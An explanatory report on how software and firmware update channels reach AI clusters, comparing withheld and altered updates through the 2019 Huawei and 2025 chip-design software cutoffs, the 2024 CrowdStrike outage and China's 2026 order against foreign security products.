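# US vendors' update channels in China's AI computing, and Chinese firmware in US data centres

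## What an update channel is and where it touches an AI cluster

An update channel is the route by which a supplier's new software or firmware reaches a machine already in use, along with the related technical support. Firmware is software stored in a hardware part to control how that part works. Most data-centre equipment depends on update channels because suppliers keep fixing faults and adding functions for years after a sale. An AI cluster, a group of servers that work together to train or run AI models, depends on many channels at once. Its accelerators (chips for AI calculation, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend processors) may come from one firm, its operating system from another, and its network cards, drives and power units from several more.

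The supplier and the cluster are often in different countries. Chinese companies have trained many of their AI models on US accelerators with US software, and US data centres contain Chinese-made parts that run their own firmware. A foreign supplier or its government can stop updates and could in principle alter them. Xinchuang, China's state programme to replace foreign hardware and software, is partly a response to that risk. How far suppliers in either country can still affect the other's machines depends on how updates are delivered, which differs considerably between parts of a machine.

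### From the supplier's build to the operator's machine

An update begins as a change to source code. The supplier's build system turns the code into a package, which the supplier tests. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, described the stages of a careful release in guidance issued with the FBI and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (CISA, 2024). The supplier's own staff use the new version first. A "canary" release then goes to a small number of customers or systems, and if nothing breaks, the supplier gradually widens the rollout, keeping the ability to stop it in an emergency. For software on customers' own premises, the canary stage can mean releasing the update to only some customers. The same control over who receives which updates, and when, would let a supplier exclude one customer altogether.

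Before releasing an update package, the supplier signs it with a secret signing key to mark it as its own, and the receiving machine checks the signature before installing. A leaked key compromises the whole process, so *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) treats protecting keys as the critical point of an update system. Designers therefore split up the power to sign. The Update Framework, a published design for secure updates, gives different roles different keys. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), it also requires several signatures and replaces keys regularly, so that the system can survive the loss of one key. A later design, Diplomat, keeps its most important keys offline. If an intruder takes over the server and its online keys, the supplier revokes those keys and rebuilds from the offline ones.

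It also matters who chooses the keys that a machine trusts. On Linux servers that use RPM, a common package format, the operator configures the trusted keys for each repository from which the machine fetches packages. An operator cut off by one supplier can therefore switch to another repository and trust a different key. With firmware, the operator often has no such choice. If the manufacturer has fixed the key in the hardware, the part will reject an outside firm's replacement firmware, even if the code is sound.

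A valid signature is evidence of who released a package and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its contents are harmless. A correctly signed package may also be old, so The Update Framework checks that a download is current as well as authentic.

The operator handles the rest of the path. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the steps in order. The operator decides how urgent the patch is, schedules it, obtains the file, confirms that it is authentic and intact, and may test it before installing it on working systems. The operator then distributes the patch to the machines that need it, checks it again, installs it, restarts whatever needs restarting and deals with side effects, if necessary by restoring the previous version. Afterwards the operator confirms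 that the patch has taken effect and keeps monitoring the software, since a change in behaviour might reveal that the patch was compromised.

The supplier controls an update's code, build, signature and release, and the operator then controls testing and installation unless it has handed those over.

### Automatic updates, mirrors and offline installation

Many operators have handed control of updates to the vendor, at least for some products. Souppaya and Scarfone distinguish between distribution controlled by the organisation and distribution controlled by the vendor, for instance from the cloud. An automatic update is one that the vendor's servers deliver without the operator approving it individually. The operator gave general consent when it set up the product, so the vendor can release each later version to the running machine without anyone at the operator looking at it.

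An operator can restore that check by running its own mirror, a local copy of the supplier's software from which it installs only what it has chosen and tested. The machines behind the mirror need no connection to the supplier. With offline installation, staff carry the package in on removable media, which Souppaya and Scarfone list alongside downloading as an ordinary way to acquire a patch. In both cases the operator still depends on the supplier for signed packages, and a mirror that receives no new ones can offer only the versions it already holds.

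Holding updates back for testing also carries risk. CISA advises suppliers to let customers control the deployment schedule, but it warns that customers who stay a release or two behind take on risks, especially when they miss a security fix. Attackers can study a new patch to find the flaw it repairs, so each published fix increases the danger to machines that lack it. Souppaya and Scarfone point out that operators who install updates quickly risk disruption, while those who test first leave the flaw open for longer and may still miss problems with the update. Such tests mostly look for accidental faults, so they offer only limited protection against deliberate tampering.

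### The parts of a cluster that take updates

Seven groups of parts in an AI cluster receive updates:

- **Accelerators.** The chip and its board run firmware. The operating system reaches them through a driver, and AI programs use libraries that sit above the driver. Nvidia's platform for this is CUDA, and Huawei's counterpart for Ascend is CANN.
- **AI frameworks**, such as PyTorch, in which engineers write and train models. The main ones are open source.
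- **The operating system**, usually a version of Linux.
- **Server firmware.** This includes the BIOS, which starts the machine, and the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the main board through which staff manage the server remotely.
- **Network equipment**: cards, switches with operating systems of their own, and optical transceivers, the plug-in modules that turn electrical signals into light and back.
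- **Security and management software**, which detects intrusions, schedules jobs and monitors the machines.
- **Power equipment**, from the supply units in the rack to batteries and inverters outside it.

Suppliers' documents give an idea of the volume. For the DGX GB200, an AI system that fills a rack, Nvidia lists separate firmware files for the management controllers in the compute trays, for two kinds of network card, for the switches' operating system, BIOS and BMC, and for the power shelves. Some of the file names contain the words "prod-signed". The guide for an older server, the DGX H100, also covers drives, the switches that connect parts inside the machine, and network cards from Intel. It lists earlier releases with numbers such as 25.04.3 and 26.03.2. These appear to give the year and month, which would mean Nvidia released five versions between April 2025 and March 2026.

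A lot of software from other suppliers runs on top of the firmware. Nvidia's published inventory for the management system of a GB200 rack includes the open-source monitoring programs Prometheus, Grafana and Loki. A Cisco server combines Ubuntu with Nvidia's driver, CUDA and network firmware, and with drive firmware from Micron. Cisco warns that compatibility between firmware and drivers can change, and tells buyers to check for an approved combination before they install anything. An operator that loses one supplier's updates may therefore have to hold back other suppliers' updates to keep a working combination.

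Few of these firmware files install automatically. In Nvidia's *Firmware Update Steps*, the operator's staff start the update with a tool, log in to the server's BMC and name the package. Nvidia only publishes the file, unlike a security vendor that updates its product from the cloud.

### Four questions, and two kinds of interference

Because the channels differ so much, "dependence on US technology" or "Chinese parts in the data centre" tells one little about who could do what. Four questions give a more precise picture of any single part:

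1. Whose code runs on it?
2. Who builds the updates and signs them?
3. Do the updates arrive without the operator's approval?
4. Can a government lawfully order the supplier to stop the updates, or to change them?

The organisation that signs an update often did not write the code in it. A Chinese Linux distribution takes most of its code from upstream projects, the open-source originals it adapts, and many contributors to those projects work for US companies. But the Chinese distributor builds the packages and signs them with its own key, so judging American control only by whose code is running would overestimate it. Flaws in the upstream code still arrive with the packages, which is easy to miss when looking only at who signed them.

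The wording about governments covers two acts, which require different kinds of access or control. Withholding means that a supplier or its government stops updates, licences or support. An altered update is one that somebody has changed so that it harms or spies on the machine that installs it.

Withholding updates requires only power over the supplier, not access to the customer's machine. A mirror or a disconnected network helps only with packages already saved. Export controls and sanctions give governments a routine legal way to impose it. The effect is usually slow, because installed software tends to keep running unless a licence expires. The damage grows as flaws become public and stay unrepaired, and as new models require drivers that the operator cannot get. Catching up later is also laborious because, as Souppaya and Scarfone point out, a missing patch may depend on all the patches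 before it. An order to stop supplying open-source code achieves much less, since anyone with a copy and enough engineers can maintain it.

Evidence that a government can withhold updates is poor evidence that it can alter them. To attack a machine through an altered update, an attacker needs a package with a valid signature, a way to deliver it to that machine, and an operator who installs it. Automatic delivery provides the route and removes the operator's decision, whereas a mirror with a testing stage lets the operator control both. A law that lets a government forbid a company to serve a customer does not by itself let it compel the company to attack that customer, and a company that complied with such an order would risk losing the trust of all its other foreign buyers.

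### One server with five suppliers

The answers can differ within a single machine. In a hypothetical example, a server is in a Shanghai data centre, and its operator keeps a mirror for the operating system.

| Part and supplier | Whose code | Who builds and signs | Automatic? | Government with direct authority over the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, US chip designer | The designer's | The designer | No, staff install files | United States |
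| Operating system, Chinese software company | Mostly upstream open source | The Chinese company | No, through the mirror | China |
| Main board and BMC, Taiwanese manufacturer | The manufacturer's, on an open-source base | The manufacturer | No, staff install files | Taiwan |
| Security software, US company | The company's | The company | Yes, from the cloud | United States |
| Power supply units, Chinese manufacturer | The manufacturer's | The manufacturer | No, and updates are rare | China |

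The United States has its most immediate influence over the server through the security software. Washington could forbid the company that makes it to serve this customer, and the company's updates reach the running server without being checked first. The security software is also the easiest part to give up, because the server can compute without it and a Chinese product can replace it.

For the accelerators, by contrast, withheld updates are a more serious threat than altered ones. The operator can keep a new driver on a test machine for a month, which gives its staff time to examine the update before deploying it widely. But only the chip's designer can sign its firmware, and an operator who wants a different supplier must buy different hardware and adapt its software.

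The operating system contains a good deal of American work but gives Washington little leverage, because the Chinese company holds both the source code and the key. The board involves a third party, its Taiwanese maker. US export rules can reach some foreign companies whose products rely on US technology, but whether they reach this one would depend on the product and the rule in force.

If the same server were in Ohio, its code, signatures and delivery arrangements would be unchanged, but the foreign suppliers would now be the makers of the operating system, the board and the power units. If the Chinese government told the power-unit manufacturer to stop issuing firmware, the American operator might not notice for years. An altered firmware file would be more worrying, though one of the operator's own staff would still have to install it.

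### Sabotage as deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, is largely why access to a rival's machines has become a question of AI strategy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state that alone possessed superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might dominate every other state or might lose control of it. Rivals would regard both outcomes as threats to their survival, so they would sabotage the project before it was complete, by anything from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centres. A government that foresaw this would hold back from trying to build it. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy,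 and their argument relies on the "relative ease" of sabotage. Remote sabotage requires some form of access, and a supplier's update channel is one conceivable kind. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention an overt use of such a channel, a firmware upgrade that would add geolocation to AI chips.

The main objection to the plan's feasibility is that sabotage would delay a determined rival without stopping it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that developers watch training closely and can return to an earlier saved version of a model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have, and AI hardware varies in make and has many operators. Hendrycks and Khoja, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), answer that frontier development still depends on enormous data centres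 and a fragile supply chain, and that its security is lax. They add that a threat can be useful without halting anything, because the rival must spend heavily on protection. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts the chance that such pressures slow AI development by six months or more at roughly 25%. MIRI's point about varied hardware matters for update channels because a supplier's channel reaches only machines that contain its parts and install its updates. A country that mixes suppliers and tests updates before installing them has already narrowed that reach.

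## When US suppliers withdrew support: Huawei in 2019 and chip-design software in 2025

Two orders from Washington led US suppliers to stop supporting Chinese customers who depended on them. The first, in May 2019, covered Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, phones and Ascend accelerators. The second, in May 2025, covered the software that China's chip designers use, and lasted about six weeks. In both cases suppliers withheld support, and the company filings and Commerce Department documents on the two episodes contain no sign of an altered update.

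### When an update counts as an export

Both orders rest on the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. BIS's *Export* defines any transmission out of the United States as an export, so an update sent from a server in California to a computer in Shanghai counts. Technical help can count too. Under BIS's *Release*, a supplier releases technology when its staff discuss it with a foreigner, in speech or in writing, in the United States or abroad. A support engineer who explains a controlled method by email may therefore need the same permission as a colleague who sends a file.

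Sending the update from a server in another country does not avoid US export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers US-origin items wherever they are, and foreign-made software if controlled US code makes up more than a set share of its value, generally 25% for China. Whether covered software needs a licence depends on the product, the destination and the customer, and a great deal of US software goes to ordinary Chinese companies without one.

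Where a supplier would need a licence, an exception covers some repairs. Its current text is in *Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The exception lets a supplier send an update that only corrects errors and does not enhance what the software can do, provided that the original software reached the customer lawfully and the update goes to that same customer. A related provision allows the minimum information that a customer needs to install, operate, check or repair a lawfully exported product. For an AI cluster, a patch that closes a security hole would probably qualify, while a driver that also supports a new type of model probably would not. Suppliers often combine both kinds of change in one release, which would fall outside the exception.

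Suppliers cannot use the bug-fix exception for customers on the Entity List, which names organisations that the US government believes are acting, or may act, against its security or foreign policy interests. The Bureau of Industry and Security says suppliers need a licence to send such a customer the items specified in its entry, and it permits almost no licence exceptions. A fix that a supplier can send freely to one Chinese company may therefore be unlawful to send to another without a licence.

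These rules generally do not cover published open-source code, so even a company on the Entity List can download it. Under the eCFR's *Published*, software is published when its owner has made it publicly available without restrictions on passing it on, for example on an open website. Encryption code must also meet an extra condition. The Linux Foundation, which hosts many large open-source projects, meets it by emailing notices to the government, and posts copies online. It also warns that a company that builds a closed product from open code must check its own compliance. A US firm's private version of a public project can therefore need a licence when the original does not.

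The government chose to exclude published code and could revisit that choice. BIS says the relevant part of the regulations sets out how far it has used its legal authority, not how far that authority extends. A narrower exclusion could obstruct future contributions and downloads, though Chinese companies would keep their existing copies.

### Huawei's temporary licence

BIS placed Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States on the Entity List on 16 May 2019. Suppliers then needed a licence to send Huawei anything that the regulations covered, including updates. Four days later BIS partly relaxed the requirement. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019), suppliers could do four things for 90 days without applying individually:

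- maintain and support networks and equipment already in full operation, including with software updates and patches, under contracts that predated the listing
- service and update Huawei phones that were on public sale by 16 May
- tell Huawei about security flaws in its products
- work with Huawei on 5G standards in recognised standards bodies.

Within those limits, suppliers could again use any licence exception available to them before the listing. They had to prepare a certification statement before each export and keep it on file.

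The licence mainly protected people who used Huawei's products. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Issues Limited Exemptions on Huawei Products* (2019), Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said it would give telecoms operators time to make other arrangements, and mentioned rural broadband networks and existing phone users. Some of those operators were American, and an immediate and complete cutoff would have left parts of the US phone network without fixes, because Huawei's equipment contained US software and Huawei could not maintain it alone. Withholding updates from a large manufacturer also withholds them from its customers, and the US government acted within days to limit the damage.

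Phones that Huawei launched after the cutoff date did not qualify. US export law still allowed Huawei to build them on the open-source part of Android, which Google publishes, but not to ship them with Google's own apps and services. Huawei responded with its own app store and services, and an operating system, HarmonyOS, which it announced in August 2019.

BIS extended the temporary licence several times before letting it lapse in August 2020. Suppliers then had to apply for individual licences to update existing Huawei networks and older phones. BIS made one narrow part of the temporary licence permanent, so security researchers could still tell Huawei about flaws that threatened working networks. The lapse affected future fixes and versions, while equipment already in use kept running.

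By then Huawei had had fifteen months to prepare. Its later announcements give some idea of how much it replaced. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, said in early 2023 that the company had replaced more than 13,000 components with Chinese parts and redesigned about 4,000 circuit boards. In April 2023 Huawei announced that its own business-management system, MetaERP, had replaced the foreign system it had used to run its finances and supply chain. It also said that it had worked with Chinese firms on design tools for chips at 14 nanometres and above, an older generation of manufacturing. These are Huawei's own accounts, and they describe how much it replaced more than how well the replacements work.

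In 2020 the US government also stopped foreign factories from using US technology to make Huawei's chips, and the resulting shortage did more visible harm to its phone business than any missing update. Huawei's case shows that a rich company with thousands of engineers can survive a long loss of US support. It is weaker evidence of how much harm the loss of updates alone would do, or how a smaller company would manage.

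### The chip-design cutoff of 2025

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to design chips and check the designs before manufacture. AI clusters can run without it, but companies need it to design new accelerators. Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, the US-based chip-design business of the German group Siemens, dominate the market. A Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025) cited a Chinese state news agency's figure of more than 70% for their combined share in China.

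BIS imposed the restriction by private letter. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) says the usual form, an "is informed" letter, tells an individual company that it needs a licence for particular exports. BIS reportedly cited an unacceptable risk that the products would reach military users in China. Customers get less warning than they do from the Entity List, which the government publishes, because the letter goes to the supplier. A customer may learn of the restriction only when a download fails.

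Cadence's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, states that from 23 May the company needed a licence to supply EDA software and technology in two export categories, 3D991 and 3E991, if any party to the transaction was in China or was a Chinese military user elsewhere. Siemens received notice of the requirement the same day. Synopsys received notice on 29 May and, as Synopsys (2025) announced, suspended its financial forecasts.

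All three companies cut off more than new sales:

- **Siemens** stopped deliveries, licensing, technical support and patches for the affected products, according to an executive whom Schnitger Corp's *Siemens’ update on US China EDA ban* (2025) quotes. It went on selling some tools for designing circuit boards.
- **Cadence** blocked downloads. A source at a Chinese chip designer told Caixin Global's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025) that by 29 May neither Cadence's software nor Calibre, a Siemens tool, was available to download, though Synopsys's still was.
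- **Synopsys** halted sales, deliveries and new orders the next day and closed SolvNetPlus, its support portal, to Chinese customers. Its internal letter, as the Taipei Times reported, applied the ban to every customer in China, including foreign companies' employees at Chinese sites.

Siemens is German, but the notice went to its software company in Texas. A Chinese customer that had chosen Siemens to reduce its exposure to the US government would have gained nothing in this case.

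Some support came back before the law changed. In early June, shortly after a phone call between Presidents Trump and Xi, Chinese engineers reported that they could again reach the Synopsys and Cadence portals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Vital chipmaking software access restored to China*. But Schnitger Corp's *Movement in the EDA/China saga* (2025) relays a Chinese blogger's account that Synopsys still blocked downloads and technical questions. That is thin evidence, but a few days later Reuters's sources similarly said that Synopsys had resumed sales of some hardware and ready-made chip designs, while its main design tools remained suspended and its portal offered limited access.

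BIS withdrew the restrictions on 2 July, 40 days after the first letters. Synopsys and Cadence said they were working to restore access. Tony Hemmelgarn, chief executive of Siemens's software business, announced on 3 July that customers had full access again and that sales and support had resumed (*A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn*, 2025).

### What the installed tools could still do

A Chinese chip designer that had Synopsys's software installed before 29 May could generally keep using it. The most detailed account is TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China* (2025), which summarises a report by the Chinese outlet MyDrivers. Contracts usually last 2 to 3.5 years, and Synopsys issues a new licence key each year. MyDrivers concluded that customers could use the tools until their contracts expired, and afterwards if they maintained the software themselves.

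That conclusion looks optimistic. It assumes that Synopsys could keep issuing the yearly keys during the ban, but Siemens included licensing among the activities it had stopped. If Synopsys also had to withhold keys, each customer's tools would have stopped working at the next renewal, at most a year away. The ban was too short to test this widely, because if renewal dates are spread evenly through the year, only about a tenth of Synopsys's Chinese customers would have reached one in the 34 days its restriction lasted.

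Synopsys's financial accounts suggest that a longer loss of updates would have hurt even customers with valid keys. In its report for the quarter to July 2025, Synopsys says it spreads revenue from most chip-design licences over the whole contract, usually three years, because it regards the licence and the updates as a single product. It considers timely updates "integral to maintaining the utility" of the software. For its simulation tools, which engineers use to test designs virtually, it accounts for updates separately from the licence. These accounting decisions are indirect evidence, since nobody withheld updates and measured the result. Still, Synopsys made them for its auditors and investors, and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the importance of updates for Washington or Beijing.

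The export rules also limit what a customer may do with software it already has. In July 2025 Cadence settled a US case over earlier sales to CSCC, a Chinese customer with links to the National University of Defense Technology. Cadence had also agreed to transfer CSCC's contracts, and tools CSCC already held, to Phytium, a Chinese processor designer. The Bureau of Industry and Security treated those transfers as further violations. A US supplier therefore cannot simply approve moving old software from one Chinese company to another, though Washington has much less power to stop Chinese firms from copying it without permission.

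### Leverage or a push towards substitutes

The argument that the software ban gave Washington leverage is that China wanted the software back and Washington could trade it. According to Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025), the ban was a response to Beijing's slow approval of rare-earth exports. Washington kept it in place when talks in London in June did not settle the matter immediately. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025) describes the reversal as part of a deal in which both countries eased restrictions on important technologies. The ban thus seems to have gained some bargaining value within weeks, before most customers' keys or contracts could have run out.

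China also had leverage. The United States was using the ban to regain access to minerals that China was withholding, so much of what it won was access it had previously had. US suppliers also had more than sales to lose in China. Beijing was reportedly delaying approval of Synopsys's $35 billion purchase of Ansys, a maker of simulation software. Synopsys completed the purchase in July, soon after the ban ended, though the timing does not prove a connection.

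Some argue that cutoffs will backfire because each one gives customers a reason to leave. The analyst at Schnitger Corp predicted that the 2025 ban would encourage piracy of US tools and strengthen Chinese rivals. If the ban lasted, those rivals could also hire the sales and support staff the US firms would have to lay off. Cadence warned investors that customers might have found replacements during the ban. But companies list many risks in such notices, so the warning shows only that Cadence thought this was possible.

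The financial results are better evidence that customers hesitated than that they replaced their US suppliers. Synopsys's revenue from ready-made chip designs fell 8% in the quarter to July 2025 compared with a year earlier, and the segment's adjusted operating income fell 49%. Its chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, said the brief restrictions had made customers hesitate over long-term investments, according to DIGITIMES. But Synopsys also blamed weak demand from a large chip manufacturer and some of its own decisions, and its sales of design software rose. Cadence reported 20% revenue growth for its second quarter and said that strength elsewhere had more than made up for the ban. Neither company's results can show whether customers have decided to leave, because a customer partway through a three-year contract can make that decision long before the supplier loses revenue.

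Huawei's history is better evidence for substitution, because its cutoff lasted for years and it replaced whole systems. The Entity List was only part of the cause, since Huawei had designed its own chips long before 2019 and the Chinese government was already promoting domestic technology. The listing made substitution more urgent, because Huawei could no longer keep a better US product while a Chinese one matured.

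The two readings mostly describe different periods. A sudden cutoff is powerful while customers have no alternative, but a long or repeated one leads to investment in alternatives. Customers also tend to start with the products that are easiest to replace. If Huawei's claim about 14-nanometre design tools is accurate, Washington's remaining leverage in 2025 came mainly from tools for more advanced chips. TrendForce's *US Rumored to Order EDA Giants to Halt Support in China* (2025) likewise placed the main danger to China in designs at 3 to 7 nanometres, a range that includes many modern AI accelerators.

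## Security software: the 2024 CrowdStrike failure and China's 2026 order against foreign products

Suppliers of security software often send updates straight to running machines, sometimes several times a day, whereas engineers at a chip designer decide when to download a new version of their design software. On 19 July 2024 the US security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The accident roughly shows how far one US company's automatic updates reached, including into China. Eighteen months later the Chinese government told companies to stop using security software from CrowdStrike and more than a dozen other foreign suppliers.

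### How one file crashed millions of computers

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each computer it protects. Between new versions of the sensor, CrowdStrike sends it "channel files", which CrowdStrike (2024) likens to instruction manuals. The files describe, among other things, the patterns of behaviour the sensor should treat as suspicious. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), the company updates them several times a day as it discovers new methods of attack.

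The fault dated from February 2024, when CrowdStrike gave the sensor a way to examine named pipes, a Windows mechanism through which programs exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that rules for the new feature could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the sensor supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for five months, because every rule until then had accepted any value for the 21st. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value. Its checking software passed the rule because it was also written for 21 inputs. When the sensor looked for the missing value, it read past the end of its data and crashed.

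Falcon crashed the whole computer because part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, whereas a crash in an ordinary program usually closes only that program. According to Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024), security companies want to run software in the kernel because it can observe the entire system there and start early enough to catch malicious programs that load before ordinary applications. Kernel software is also hard to disable, even for an intruder with administrator rights. But Microsoft says that on every operating system, kernel software cannot fail and restart as an application can.

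CrowdStrike distributed the faulty file for 78 minutes on 19 July 2024, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The channel's full reach was greater, because the file could crash only Windows computers that had a recent sensor and were online during those 78 minutes. Many of the affected computers did important work, and *Global tech outage raises security alert* (Shao, 2024) cites almost 30,000 delayed flights and nearly 7,000 cancellations on 19 July. Correcting the file did not repair computers that had already crashed. By 29 July, the number of Windows sensors online had returned to about 99% of its earlier level.

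Checking the file's authenticity would not have helped, because it came from CrowdStrike. A gradual release might have limited the damage, but CrowdStrike introduced staged releases for these files only after the failure, when it also let customers choose where and when to install them. *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage*, from CIS, a US non-profit that advises on security, notes that a sensor keeps working if the customer pauses its channel files but becomes less effective over time.

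### Why China was largely unaffected

CrowdStrike released the file just after noon on a Friday in Beijing, when office computers were on, and just after midnight on the US east coast. If Chinese companies had used Falcon as widely as American ones did, they would have been at least as exposed.

Yet the failure had little effect in China. Gao Feng of the research firm Gartner told CNBC, in a report carried by NBC Los Angeles, that it had affected only some foreign companies there and had barely disrupted public life. Chinese state media reported normal international flights at Beijing's two airports and no large-scale failures at the three biggest state airlines. The South China Morning Post's *Microsoft outage leaves China largely untouched as tech self-sufficiency campaign pays off* (2024) reports that the crashes hit foreign businesses and luxury hotels. An employee of a foreign company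 in Shanghai told the newspaper that nearly everyone's computer in the office had crashed early that afternoon and that the monthly accounts would be late. Shao reports that a manager at 360, a large Chinese security company, said industries with significant overseas operations were also affected.

None of these accounts gives the number of machines affected in China, and most date from the day of the failure or shortly after, but they agree on who was hit and why. Li Xiaodong, vice-chairman of the Internet Society of China, said in The Straits Times' *Tech outage leaves China unscathed showcasing drive for selfsufficiency* that CrowdStrike had very few Chinese users. The foreign offices probably had Falcon because their parent companies installed it worldwide, so CrowdStrike's update channel could reach into China without the company selling anything there.

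The manager at 360, which sells a competing product, credited China's technological self-reliance. That explanation is at best partly right. Chinese companies did have domestic security software, but Windows accounted for about 87% of personal computers shipped in mainland China in 2023, a higher share than in the rest of the world. Most of the Chinese offices that worked normally that Friday were therefore probably using an American operating system, whose own update channel happened not to fail. Those offices were also unlikely to buy from CrowdStrike. The head of a firm that publishes foreign software in China pointed out to CNBC that many of the threats Falcon is designed to stop come from China.

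### What follows for AI clusters

Most AI clusters run Linux, and CrowdStrike says Linux machines do not use the file that caused the crashes. A Linux cluster in China with Falcon on every server would therefore have kept running on 19 July, so the lack of reported damage to clusters is not evidence that they were beyond CrowdStrike's reach. CrowdStrike's general lack of Chinese customers is better evidence, because companies that did not use Falcon on their office computers are unlikely to have bought it for their AI servers. That reasoning does not extend to other US security suppliers, because they had offices and customers in China.

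Linux does not protect a cluster from this type of failure either. A cluster is exposed if its servers run security software with deep access to the system and accept the supplier's files automatically. Isolating the servers from the internet, or passing updates through a mirror the operator controls, would remove much of the exposure. But if engineers manage the cluster from Windows laptops, a failure that disables the laptops could still leave it running with few people able to attend to it.

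The accident is also a limited guide to deliberate sabotage. It shows that a supplier can disable millions of machines in little more than an hour when nothing delays its files, but not that the US government could lawfully order a company to do so. A large cluster could resume training from a saved version of its model, though the lost work and repairs could still make that week expensive.

### The order of January 2026

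On 14 January 2026 Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people briefed on the matter, that Chinese authorities had told domestic companies to stop using security software from more than a dozen US and Israeli firms (*Beijing tells Chinese firms to stop using US and Israeli cybersecurity software*, The Star). Two of the people named the US companies Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Broadcom-owned VMware, and Israel's Check Point. The third named a dozen more, including CrowdStrike, SentinelOne, and Mandiant and Wiz, which are both linked to Google's parent company.

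The authorities said they were concerned that the software could collect confidential information and send it abroad. This could happen without anyone altering an update, because many security products routinely send data to their supplier. CrowdStrike, for instance, uses data from its customers' sensors to improve its detection of attacks. The Chinese concern therefore covers more than sabotage, and a mirror that delays updates would not address it.

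There is good evidence that the order exists, because Bloomberg saw the document. Reuters could not establish how many companies had received it, and two Chinese government bodies it approached had not replied. The German technology site heise online knew of no public announcement. Lee (2026), in *China bans cybersecurity products from top US, Israeli firms*, reports that the order told organisations to identify any products from the listed companies and replace them with Chinese ones by the end of June 2026. The order accused the suppliers of having ties to intelligence agencies but gave no evidence. A notice from the securities regulator, dated 19 December 2025, had already complained of unspecified "security issues" in Palo Alto's products.

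The order changed little for several suppliers. CrowdStrike, SentinelOne, Recorded Future and Claroty said they did not sell in China, and McAfee said it made products for consumers. Orca Security, an Israeli company, said nobody had notified it. Check Point said much the same in SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Firms React to China's Reported Software Ban*, adding that it would keep supporting its customers in China, mostly international companies and some local ones. Broadcom, Palo Alto and Fortinet, which all list several offices in China, did not respond to Reuters.

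It is unclear whether the order applies to foreign companies' offices in China, where most of the country's CrowdStrike crashes occurred. Reuters said the order went to domestic companies, while Bloomberg said it went to companies in the country. If foreign companies' offices are exempt, the order would leave in place much of the American security software that the 2024 failure revealed in China.

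Security may not have been the only motive for the ban, because some of the listed companies had published reports accusing China of hacking, which China denies. Reuters later reported, in an article carried by Claims Journal (2026), that Palo Alto had removed from a February report wording that linked China to a global spying campaign. Two people familiar with the matter said the company feared retaliation against itself or its customers. If they are right, the ban gave Beijing some influence over what an American supplier published, while also reducing that supplier's access to Chinese networks.

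### Small purchases with deep access

Security and virtualisation software costs little compared with a cluster's accelerators, but it can control or observe much of the system. The products on the list do this in different ways.

A security agent such as CrowdStrike's sensor gives its supplier a more direct route into a running server than any other product on the list. To reduce the danger of crashes, Microsoft planned a private preview of a system that lets security products run outside the Windows kernel, as ordinary applications do, according to CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*. A faulty file would then be less likely to crash the computer, though the supplier could still send it without the operator's approval.

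Firewalls, a main product of Palo Alto, Fortinet and Check Point, inspect traffic where one network meets another. A firewall can protect a Linux cluster without running any software on the cluster's servers. If it fails, the servers can keep calculating but may lose contact with their users or with data stored elsewhere. Its supplier sends frequent lists of new threats, and a firewall that stops receiving them gradually becomes less useful, much like a paused sensor.

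VMware's main product is a hypervisor, software that divides one physical server into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. The hypervisor runs beneath those operating systems and controls their access to memory, storage and the network, so a fault in it can affect all of them at once. Operators generally schedule hypervisor updates themselves, so an altered update is harder to deliver to a hypervisor than to a security agent. Withheld updates are the more likely problem, because replacing a hypervisor means moving every virtual machine on it to another system. Many large training clusters don't use virtual machines, so VMware probably matters more for the business systems around a cluster than for training.

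Reuters observed that such access could in theory enable spying or sabotage. Washington acted on a similar fear before Beijing did, removing the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software from US government networks in 2017 and banning sales of Kaspersky products nationwide in 2024.

Chinese customers have many domestic alternatives. SecurityWeek cites a count of more than 5,000 Chinese cybersecurity companies, and an analysis that found some kind of government connection at all of the top 20. A Chinese security agent that runs in the kernel and updates automatically could still fail the way CrowdStrike's did.

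### Compliance and the review of Palo Alto

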